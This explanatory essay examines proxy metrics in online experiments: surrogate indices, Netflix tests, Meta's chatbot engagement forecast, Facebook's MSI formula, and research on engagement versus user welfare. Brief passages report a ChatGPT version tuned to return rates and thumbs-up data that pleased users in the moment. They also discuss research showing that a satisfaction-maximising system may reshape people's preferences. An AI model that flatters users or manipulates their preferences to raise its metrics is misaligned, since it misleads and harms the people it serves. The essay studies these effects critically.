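Few companies can run a three-month experiment for every change, so many try to predict the late outcome from several early ones. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out the standard method in *The Surrogate Index* (2025). Analysts use records of past users to build a formula that predicts the late outcome from early behaviour. They apply it to both groups in a new experiment, and the difference between the average predictions is the estimated long-run effect. The estimate is sound if the change affects the late outcome only through the early measures, and if the relationship in the old records still holds.

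To return to the search engine, suppose its records show that

chance of still being a user in a year = 0.30 + 0.04 × sessions − 0.05 × queries per session

The worse version then lowers the predicted chance from 60% to 53.5%. Suppose an analyst had instead looked only at total queries, in records where most people typed about two per session. The best fit would have been 0.20 + 0.02 × queries, which predicts a rise from 60% to 65%. Adding queries per session reverses the direction of the prediction, but the analyst has to suspect that it matters before including it. If the worse results also misinformed people without changing how they searched, neither formula would reflect that harm.

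A company with a long history of A/B tests can check whether past changes that raised the proxy also raised the long-term outcome. This tests the proxy more directly than data on past users does. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2024), by Nilesh Tripuraneni and colleagues, uses past tests to find the mix of early metrics that best tracks long-term effects. The best mix depends on the size of the new test, because a noisy metric is less useful in a small test, however closely it relates to the goal.

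Chance differences between groups can distort this approach. If one group happens to have more keen users, it will score higher on both the proxy and the late outcome, even if the change did nothing. Over hundreds of tests with tiny effects, these chance differences can look like a strong relationship between the two measures. Researchers at Netflix, led by Aurélien Bibaut, published a method to correct for this in 2024.

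Netflix had already tried surrogate indices on 200 of its own A/B tests. Vickie Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from 63 days about 95% of the time. But the shorter method missed at least a fifth of the changes that would have been approved using 63 days of data. The 63-day benchmark is also short compared with the years Netflix hopes to keep its subscribers.

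Netflix also measures the combined effect of its approved changes. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 60-day experiment that Netflix ran on more than 8.5 million subscribers from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement released along the way. Total viewing rose in the second group and shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. Measuring the approved changes again, all together, guards against the regressional failure described earlier. But the gain is still in viewing, and to check that viewing tracks value to the firm, as Zielnicki and colleagues assume, Netflix would need to follow the two groups' cancellations for much longer.

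### A proxy for a chatbot's proxy

Companies want to predict how a new version of a chatbot will perform before any user sees it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta built because it had more candidate versions of an AI assistant than it could A/B test, and each test needs seven days to measure engagement. The researchers trained a model on past conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They ran each candidate on the same 4,832 examples, scored its replies with that model, and converted the scores into a forecast of the A/B result.

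On 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the raw score made 72 confident predictions. Of these, 24 were right, 31 pointed the wrong way, and 17 were for comparisons where the experiment found no clear difference. The full formula, which combined the raw score with three other facts about each comparison, made 75 confident predictions, of which 58 were right and none pointed the wrong way.

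Nearly all of the improvement came from one of those facts, whether the candidate belonged to a more or less capable tier of models than the version it would replace. When the tiers differed, 31 of the raw score's 32 confident predictions were backwards. This is close to the surrogate paradox, because a score trained to recognise replies that bring people back ranked whole models in the wrong order. The formula had no clear advantage over the raw score when both versions came from the same tier, which is the kind of comparison Meta mostly uses it for.

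Li and colleagues say that the forecast should help decide which candidates get tested but must never decide a launch. They note that people may return within six hours because the assistant helped them or because it didn't, and that tuning towards engagement can reward needlessly long conversations. OpenAI ran into this problem in practice after releasing a version of ChatGPT that had done well on return rates. At Meta, launches still depend on A/B tests and human review. But those A/B tests also measure engagement, over seven days instead of six hours, so they can show that the forecast predicts engagement, which Li and colleagues themselves say is not the same as user welfare.

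### Which long run?

Experiments can therefore test a proxy against any later outcome that somebody records. A company that repeats the test can also detect proxy drift. Suppose that five years ago, changes that raised watch time by 1% also raised retention by half a point, and that similar changes now have no effect on retention. The company can then conclude that watch time has stopped working as a proxy for retention.

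Some causes of drift are hard to catch this way. A change can pass its test and then do harm after launch, as people who make a living from the platform adapt to it. For example, video makers have little reason to change their thumbnails for a test on 1% of viewers, but they have more reason once the change reaches everyone. Hohnhold and colleagues likewise note that an experiment that divides users into groups can't capture how advertisers and publishers will react.

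A longer or larger experiment would help with much of this, but it would not show which later outcome to check the proxy against. Google's study counted it as a loss when people learned to ignore ads. It was a loss for Google, but a user who no longer notices ads may be having a better time. The "lifetime value" that Simionato and colleagues calculate is a total of ad clicks. A subscriber who cancels a streaming service to get more sleep counts as a retention failure, whatever the sleep is worth to that person.

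Suppose a company ran a ten-year test and found that one feed kept 2% more users while another left people better informed. The test would have measured both effects accurately, but someone would still have to decide which mattered more. Kohavi and colleagues advise companies to be guided by customer lifetime value, meaning what a customer is worth to the business over time. That is sensible for a firm, and far better than counting queries, but under that standard harm to users matters only if it makes them leave or spend less.

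## What happened when Facebook tuned its feed to "meaningful social interactions"?

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would tune its feed for something closer to users' welfare, even if people then spent less time on it. The new metric was meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and shares on posts. Most of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal posts and memos that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress in 2021. The case is unusually easy to follow because staff argued about the metric in writing for nearly three years.

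### Two reasons for one change

Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less during 2017, and they had been writing fewer personal updates for years. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on the documents, Hagey and Horwitz write that some staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams who studied the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that videos and other professional content were partly to blame. In the 2018 presentation that Cameron and colleagues published, the employee who called it "slightly blasphemous" to question ranking blamed ranking itself. The employee argued that because a ranked feed rarely shows posts from near-strangers, there is no downside to befriending them, and people then share less about their own lives.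 Colleagues disagreed in the comments.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly gave a different reason. He wrote that he was changing product teams' goal from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people have more meaningful social interactions, as Fortune (2018) reported. He cited research that linked contact with other people to wellbeing and found less benefit in passively watching videos or reading articles. He expected time on the site and some kinds of engagement to fall.

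Zuckerberg said the change would help the business in the long run. In a post about three weeks later, which WGBH (2018) quotes, he wrote that time spent interacting with people is "more profitable" than time spent passively on video or news, because people will put up with ads to see something they care about. He also disclosed that total time on Facebook had dropped by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017. Because that drop followed earlier changes to video recommendations, it doesn't measure the effect of MSI, but it suggests that the company would accept some loss of viewing time.

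The decline in comments and posts was the less public reason for the change. In an internal training video that Hagey and Horwitz describe, an employee gave both reasons. The employee said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and also a business reason to act: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

### How the points worked

The News Feed team adopted the goal in November 2017 and had a first formula by the end of December. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same leak, Metz explains how the team chose the weights. The team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of response.

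The survey measures whether a comment means more to people than a like, while the experiments test whether a comment is better at getting people to post again. The company wanted to reverse a decline in posting.

In the formula for early 2018, a like scored 1 point. A reaction such as "love" or "angry" scored 5, as did a reshare with no added text. A significant comment, message or reshare scored 30. (Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for event RSVPs, and Metz gives 15.) A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words, so "You people are ruining this country" would count but "Congratulations to you both" would not. The team could then multiply the points by a figure for closeness, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

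Compare a holiday photo with a post that starts a row about immigration, taking the multiplier for friends as 1.

| | Points each | Holiday photo | Immigration post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 likes: 200 | 40 likes: 40 |
| Reactions | 5 | 10 reactions: 50 | 30 reactions: 150 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 comments: 60 | 20 comments: 600 |
| Total | | 310 | 790 |

The photo drew more than twice as many responses as the argument, but the argument scores two and a half times as many points, most of them from 20 comments. An insulting comment counts as much as a kind one of the same length. The closeness multiplier only sometimes corrects this. If everyone in the argument is a stranger to the author, its score drops to 237, below the photo's. If they all belong to the same group, it drops to 395, which is still above the photo's. If they are all friends, it stays at 790.

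The survey gave Facebook reason to give closeness between people more weight. People found more meaning in whom they interacted with than in the type of interaction, and many cared little about having their posts reshared. Yet the type of interaction could change a score thirtyfold, while the multiplier for groups cut it by 50% and the one for strangers by 70%. Comments are rarer than likes, which may explain part of the difference. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the team's note doesn't mention a survey about the content of people's posts or comments.

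At least one Facebook employee asked early on, as "devil's advocate", whether weighting reactions five times as heavily as likes would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable content (Nieman Lab, 2021). In the public announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, the head of News Feed promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting (Mosseri, 2018). Such a rule can catch "comment YES if you agree", but an article that genuinely angers half its readers is harder to exclude.

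### Better metrics, worse posts

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. In August 2018 tests, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people who used Facebook each day, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Staff wrote in a November 2019 note that revenue had risen too. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz writes that time spent looking at the feed rose. Both could be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook, but the disagreement leaves it unclear how much the company gave up.

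Facebook relied less on MSI where the metric reduced use. In April 2018 staff found that it was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India. By the end of September they had identified 11 countries for a mix of MSI and more video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions. Metz describes these decisions as based on how much people used Facebook, and doesn't mention whether their conversations had become more or less meaningful.

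In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down, despite more favorable metrics. Part of the original idea was right, since people found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

Publishers soon complained. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that his company's most divisive material was spreading furthest. He cited a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. Articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

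That anecdote comes from an interested party, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher tested a related claim that November and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks. The pattern held at other popular publishers. This is only a correlation, since a shocking story can attract both clicks and angry comments. It supports Peretti's point about what worked for publishers but doesn't establish that MSI was the cause.

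The evidence on political parties is weaker because it comes from the parties themselves, which have an obvious motive to blame an algorithm for their tone. In an April 2019 report, two Facebook researchers passed on complaints from parties across Europe that the change had made politics worse. Spanish parties said that they tried not to attack opponents but that "you use what works". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

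Stars and Stripes (2021), reprinting a Washington Post investigation, reports an outside analysis by Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender. He found that a mix of positive and negative posts by the major Polish parties had done well before 2018, but that afterward negative posts were more likely to be shared widely. However, Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to turn more negative in 2015, after it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski covered only official pages, and much of the fighting happened elsewhere. His data fit the claim that attacks had become more rewarding, but they do not confirm that the parties changed their tone in response.

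Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, concluded that the change possibly doubled the total shares of local Republican parties' posts in the United States, relative to Democratic ones, in the first half of 2019, even though Democratic parties posted more often. Engadget reported in *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* that engagement with Republican pages did not jump in the same way on Twitter, which makes a general shift in political mood a less likely explanation. Reuning still cautioned that nobody could identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

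Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. The political share of these posts rose after the 2018 change because non-political posts became scarcer. The data cover what pages published, not what users saw in their feeds, so the rise could have happened because owners of hobby and entertainment pages posted less once Facebook showed their work to fewer people. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found that engagement with news links fell until the end of 2017 and then rose until early 2020. Engagement with links to other sites followed a similar pattern, and the study could not separate the algorithm's effect from that of outside events.

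Facebook's data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Facebook had introduced the "meaningful social interactions" metric to bring friends together, but it also rewarded posts for spreading among strangers. In April 2019, one of the data scientists proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

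Some of the gap between MSI and meaningful contact existed from the first day, when a six-word insult could score 30 points. Proxy drift would require the gap to have grown, most plausibly as publishers and political parties learned to exploit the formula. The evidence for that growth comes largely from the publishers' and parties' own statements.

### The repairs

Facebook revised the weights several times, cutting the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5 and then, around 1 October 2020, to zero. Its data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Metz reports that staff choosing between 0 and 0.5 asked the communications department which would be more "externally defendable". In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

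After the weight reached zero, data scientists found that users got less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before, according to Nieman Lab. Because activity didn't fall, the repair doesn't show whether the company put engagement or wellbeing first. Staff had also proposed a repair that might reduce engagement, and adopting one that did would have been better evidence of the company's priorities.

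The proposal concerned "downstream MSI". If a cousin shared an article with you, Facebook's models predicted your own response and also estimated how many comments and shares the article would get if you passed it on. This second estimate helped decide how high the article appeared in your feed. In early tests, reducing the boost from this estimate for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020.

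Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal notice, describes a plan to go further in countries at risk of violence. For a month, staff would remove the prediction of downstream shares for all content, because the software that recognised civic posts missed many of them in those countries. They would also test slowing fast-moving reshares and demoting posts that were two or more reshares deep. They planned to judge each option by its effect on inflammatory content, misinformation and "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions", which shows that at least one team classed MSI as a measure of growth.

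Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, proposed a wider rollout to Zuckerberg. In an April 2020 memo about the meeting, she wrote, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She reported that he was open to a test, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In this summary of his view, she gave MSI as the reason and did not mention revenue or time. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

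### The company's defence

Facebook maintained that its goal had not changed. According to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said in 2021 that the goal "is in the name" and was to favour posts that prompt interactions, particularly conversations, between family and friends. The spokesperson said later changes to the ranking also served that goal. Another told Metz that MSI was based on substantial research and that the company had run three tests before launch, trying it at various strengths on some users. The surveys support the claim about research. The tests, like other A/B tests, could not have shown how publishers would adapt after launch.

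Asked about Stepanov's memo in an NPR interview (Texas Public Radio, 2021), Facebook executive Monika Bickert said that MSI prioritised conversations between family and friends, which research had found to be good for wellbeing. If so, Zuckerberg was protecting something good for users when he refused to sacrifice MSI. But the proposal dealt with posts spread through chains of reshares, the part of MSI that least resembles a conversation between relatives.

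*What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), by Facebook's then head of global affairs, replied to the newspaper's whole series without discussing MSI. Clegg accused the newspaper of attributing "egregiously false motives" to the company and argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that Facebook pushed anger for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads beside angry posts. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the company set out to make people angry, but the staff's complaint could hold without that intention, because the formula gave a comment 30 points whatever its tone.

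Facebook also denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and some experimental evidence supports that denial. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) cites studies run with Meta in which a chronological feed, the removal of reshares and fewer posts from like-minded sources all left political polarisation unchanged. But like Facebook's own tests, these studies altered only participants' feeds, so they can't show whether MSI changed what publishers and parties wrote.

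In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former employee who had worked on harmful content explained that many of the leaked documents are casual posts by people who had no part in the decisions, and that the redacted names make it hard to tell which. This is a good reason to discount one employee's remark that MSI had polarised their mother, but it applies much less to the weights or to Stepanov's account of a meeting where she presented the proposal.

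### A bad measure or a different aim?

Facebook may have wanted people to have better contact with their friends, chosen a crude measure in a hurry, and improved it as evidence came in. The surveys, the closeness multipliers and the removal of the angry reaction fit that explanation. Or it may have wanted people to comment and post more, which MSI measured fairly well, at least for the first year. The decline in 2017, the experiments on posting and the changes in India fit this second explanation.

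Each account can largely explain the evidence for the other. A company that cares about wellbeing still has to keep its users, and a company that wants engagement has good reason to ask people what they like and to remove anger when doing so doesn't reduce engagement. Even the refusal in Stepanov's memo fits both, because Zuckerberg could have been protecting MSI as a measure of friendship or of activity.

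A better test would be a change that made people value their feeds more and comment less. Something close to the reverse happened in the summer of 2018. Many users thought their feeds had got worse, but comments fell more slowly, and Facebook kept the metric. Those users may just have been missing videos they enjoyed, though, and a company might reasonably wait longer than one summer before abandoning a major change. The employee in the training video saw no conflict between the two aims, because people would leave an app that was bad for them. If the executives agreed, they may never have decided which aim MSI was meant to serve.

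## Does engagement measure what users want?

In the summer of 2018 many Facebook users said their feeds had got worse, while the company's metrics looked better. Anyone who sides with the metrics needs a reason to trust what people do over what they say. The usual reason is an argument with two premises:

1. People choose what they value.
2. Engagement records what people choose.

If both are true, engagement measures what people value. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Many economists trust behaviour more. Milli and colleagues explain that survey answers may not predict what people do, and that people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear. People also give up an hour of their time to watch an hour of videos, whereas complaining about them in a survey takes almost no time or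 effort.

### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, doubt that people always choose what they value. They imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes someone will move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would probably be right if it had held salad.

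Their model treats a person scrolling through a feed as two decision-makers. The impulsive side reacts to each item, and if the item appeals to it, the person goes straight on to the next. The reflective side gets to decide whether to leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective side's benefit as the user's real welfare. It depends on four numbers:

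- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
- W is the value of what the person could have done with the time instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side is still interested.
- p is the "moreishness" of the feed, the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side.

A session has two phases. While the reflective side is interested, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then the interest runs out, but the person keeps scrolling until an item fails to hook them. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Adding the phases gives:

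expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and a company tries two changes to its feed.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double session length, so an A/B test of session length would show the same result for both. But one doubles the user's benefit, while the other reduces it to zero because the five extra items take away as much benefit as the first five provided.

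The posts that hook people may also be better posts, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session from 5 items to 6 and raises the benefit from 5 to 6. At p = 0.8 the session reaches 9 items, but the benefit has fallen to 4.2. At about p = 0.9 the session reaches 13.6 items and the benefit is zero. If the company raises p any further, the user's reflective side stops opening the app and use drops to zero at once. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this sudden drop to people announcing that they are deleting their accounts, often after being among the heaviest users.

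If the company relied on visit counts, it would notice too late that users were benefiting less. In the model, people keep visiting as long as they expect any benefit at all, so the number of visits stays steady while the benefit shrinks.

The company in this model wants only to make its users happy. It fails because it has data on their behaviour but not on their welfare. A volunteer who built a browser extension to re-rank the feed using the same data would make the same mistake. A feed that wastes people's time is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended it to.

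### Temptation and the alternatives

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, work out what a site should recommend to a user like this. They separate an item's enrichment, which is what the person gets from it, from its temptation, which is its pull at the moment of choice. The person picks whichever option has the highest score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

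λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much enrichment counts in a person's choices. The options include whatever the person could do elsewhere. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the alternative to the site is online gambling.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Cat video | 3 | 6 | 5.25 |
| Online gambling | 1 | 5 | 4.0 |

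If the site recommends only the lecture, the person gambles and gets 1. If it recommends the science show, the person watches it and gets 6. If it recommends both the show and the cat video, the person picks the cat video and gets 3. Adding the cat video therefore lowers the person's result from 6 to 3, which couldn't happen if people always chose what they valued most, because they would ignore the video.

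Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to always recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the person leaves for something else. If a student would otherwise be revising for an exam, the best recommendation may be something dull enough that the student goes back to work. A company that sells advertising has little reason to adopt this policy.

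The proof assumes that the site knows how enriching and how tempting each item is. In practice, the site would have to estimate both. Anwar and colleagues do this by combining choices with ratings, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. In simulations, including one built from real film ratings, their method beat recommenders based on clicks or ratings alone. But the simulated users chose according to the model, so these results show that the method works if real people do too.

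### How much use do people regret in advance?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure the problem in real users in *Digital Addiction* (2021). According to Brookings' summary of the research, also titled *Digital addiction*, they ran two interventions in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults, focusing on six platforms. In one, they temporarily paid people to use social media less. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit. In the other, they let people limit their own future screen time, an option that someone with perfect self-control would not need, and those people cut their use substantially.

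Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment. If it is roughly right, most use has other causes, so engagement still carries a good deal of information about what people want.

Setting a limit is also a choice, so someone who believes in revealed preferences has to count it as evidence of what people want. What people choose tonight conflicts with what they choose for tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. This makes the problem worse than in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, which assumes that a user's reflective side correctly predicts how much time they will lose. A person who underestimates the loss may keep opening an app that does them net harm.

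### Users who wish the platform away

People with excellent self-control can also use a platform they wish did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this through experiments in which the answers of American college students who used TikTok and Instagram had financial consequences. They compared how much students would need to be paid to leave a platform on their own with how much they would value everyone leaving together.

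According to a brief on an early draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, users would need to be paid $59 to deactivate TikTok while others in their network stayed, and $47 to deactivate Instagram. Yet they would pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, deactivate TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. For a typical TikTok user, leaving alone is therefore $87 ($59 + $28) worse than leaving along with everyone else.

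The standard economic measure compares using a product with not using it while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, the students gained from both TikTok and Instagram. Once Bursztyn and colleagues counted the harm to people who stay off, the platforms made the students worse off overall. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, which reports on the 2024 draft, puts the share of users who were worse off at 60% for TikTok and 46% for Instagram.

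Given that their friends are on the platform, these students do choose what they value, but their choice doesn't show whether they want the platform to exist. A/B tests can't show this either, because they change the product for some users and leave it the same for everyone else. The finding may not hold for older people, who may mind missing out less. It also concerns whether TikTok should exist, not how it ranks videos, so a better feed could still leave students using a platform they wish didn't exist.

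### What a click records

Engagement doesn't always record a choice about what to watch or read. Autoplay adds videos that nobody picked, and people also click for strategic reasons. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom had interacted with something, or held back from doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Some users organise to promote authors who they believe the algorithm suppresses, and their likes show what they want other people to see. The paper also shows mathematically that such a campaign can raise total engagement, so a company may record a protest against its algorithm as a success.

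Replies raise another problem, because people often reply to object. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about their personal values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition and caring. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to each person. Finally, they correlated each person's ranking of the values with the ranking in those posts, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal.

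Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30). But when X's algorithm selected from those posts, it favoured values slightly opposed to the users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked or reposted correlated with their values at between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to showed almost no correlation (0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats). Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but Twitter's published weights favoured them heavily. If someone who values kindness keeps replying to cruel posts to condemn them, a model that predicts replies will learn to show them more cruel posts.

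Epstein and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility that experiments still have to test, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 actions by 149 people. Users may also want to see posts that don't match their values. For example, a person can care deeply about others and still enjoy reading about crime.

### Ranking by what people say they want

If behaviour is an unreliable guide to what users want, a company could ask them instead. Milli and colleagues simulated this using the roughly twenty posts that each participant in their Twitter study had rated. They scored each post 1 if the participant wanted to see posts like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts.

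The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's own selection, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but nearly all of that improvement came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When Milli and colleagues chose the less hostile of equally wanted posts, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

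The simulation used only twenty posts per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. A platform with millions of posts might therefore find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read. Still, the result supports a common objection to relying on stated preferences, which is that people may ask for a feed that flatters their side.

Users may also ask for things they never use. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The wish to see the film was sincere, but a service that relied on that wish would have recommended a DVD that went unwatched.

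Surveys are proxies too. Few people answer them, so a company trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, partly from their behaviour. For most posts, the "satisfaction" score is therefore a prediction. If the company tunes its feed to that prediction, the mechanisms that cause proxy drift apply to it as well. Tuning to quick ratings can also favour whatever pleases users in the moment, as OpenAI found with thumbs-up data from ChatGPT.

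Many platforms nevertheless rank partly by predicted survey answers, although engagement still dominates most rankings. Meta has trained a model to predict survey answers about Reels, its short videos, in addition to its "worth your time" surveys, and YouTube measures satisfaction in a similar way. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using surveys in ranking can improve retention. But retention is itself a measure of behaviour, and people may return to a platform because their friends are trapped there too.

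Measuring Musk's "unregretted user-seconds" would require a different survey, one that asks people later how they feel about the time they spent. Epstein and colleagues found that the feed still did not match users' stated values in the year after Musk first described this goal.

Some critics object that ranking by anything other than people's choices is paternalistic. Anwar and colleagues reply that their recommender imposes no outside morality and only decides which side of the user to serve. They suggest letting people choose between the two kinds of feed when they join, and predict that everyone would choose the feed from their recommender, because people make that decision with their reflective side. The prediction depends on how they define temptation, since someone who has worked a long shift may, on reflection, want cat videos.

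The objection is strongest against a company that quietly hides what it considers bad for people, and very weak against one that offers them a screen-time limit. It also doesn't support ranking by clicks, because a company that does so has also decided which of a user's conflicting preferences to serve.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

Field experiments can show whether a different ranking leaves people better off. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports a six-month test with 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. A browser extension showed people either the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, posts that defied political stereotypes, or news from reliable sources.

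Averaged over the five alternatives, time spent per day fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People's dislike of the opposing party, relative to their own party, fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Their well-being did not measurably change, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.04 standard deviations).

The rise on X suggests that a company can tune its feed for years and still miss changes that would increase use. The results also give reformers reason for caution, because a feed that is better for society by the researchers' standard can be slightly worse for the person reading it. The worse experiences came mainly from two of the feeds, the one that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes, and each served an aim the researchers had chosen. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted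 toxic ones reduced hostility between the parties without a significant decline in people's experience.

These effects are small, partly because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. An earlier ten-day experiment on X by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.5 points here. Milli and colleagues note that Piccardi's team did this without reducing likes or shares.

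### When the feed changes what people want

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found signs that a feed can change what users want, which all the tests above treat as fixed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became more engaged (by 0.14 standard deviations), with no significant change in their well-being. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. Of those whose accounts the researchers could check, 11.7% followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of people who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. People who had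 already been using it kept following the accounts they had found.

Some of this may be discovery, in which the feed introduces people to accounts they would always have liked without changing their tastes. The experiment can't distinguish discovery from a change in taste. Either way, the result complicates the studies by Milli and by Epstein, which treat the accounts people follow as evidence of deliberate choices. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may have suggested many of those accounts.

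The habits that Allcott and colleagues found raise a similar difficulty, because using a platform today makes people want to use it more tomorrow. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the general problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). A system that maximises people's satisfaction over time may do so by changing what satisfies them. They compared eight ways of defining the right objective when preferences can change, and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.

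Suppose a viewer rates documentaries 7 and short clips 5. After a year on a feed full of clips, the viewer rates clips 8 and documentaries 4. The feed replaced documentaries worth 7 with clips worth 5 by the old ratings, but those clips are worth 8 by the new ones, so a company that tracked average satisfaction would report an improvement. People also learn to love difficult music and are glad they did, so the new taste isn't automatically suspect. But asking the viewer which ratings should count may not help, because the answer could depend on whether the company asks before or after the change.

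## Did executives want what the metrics measured?

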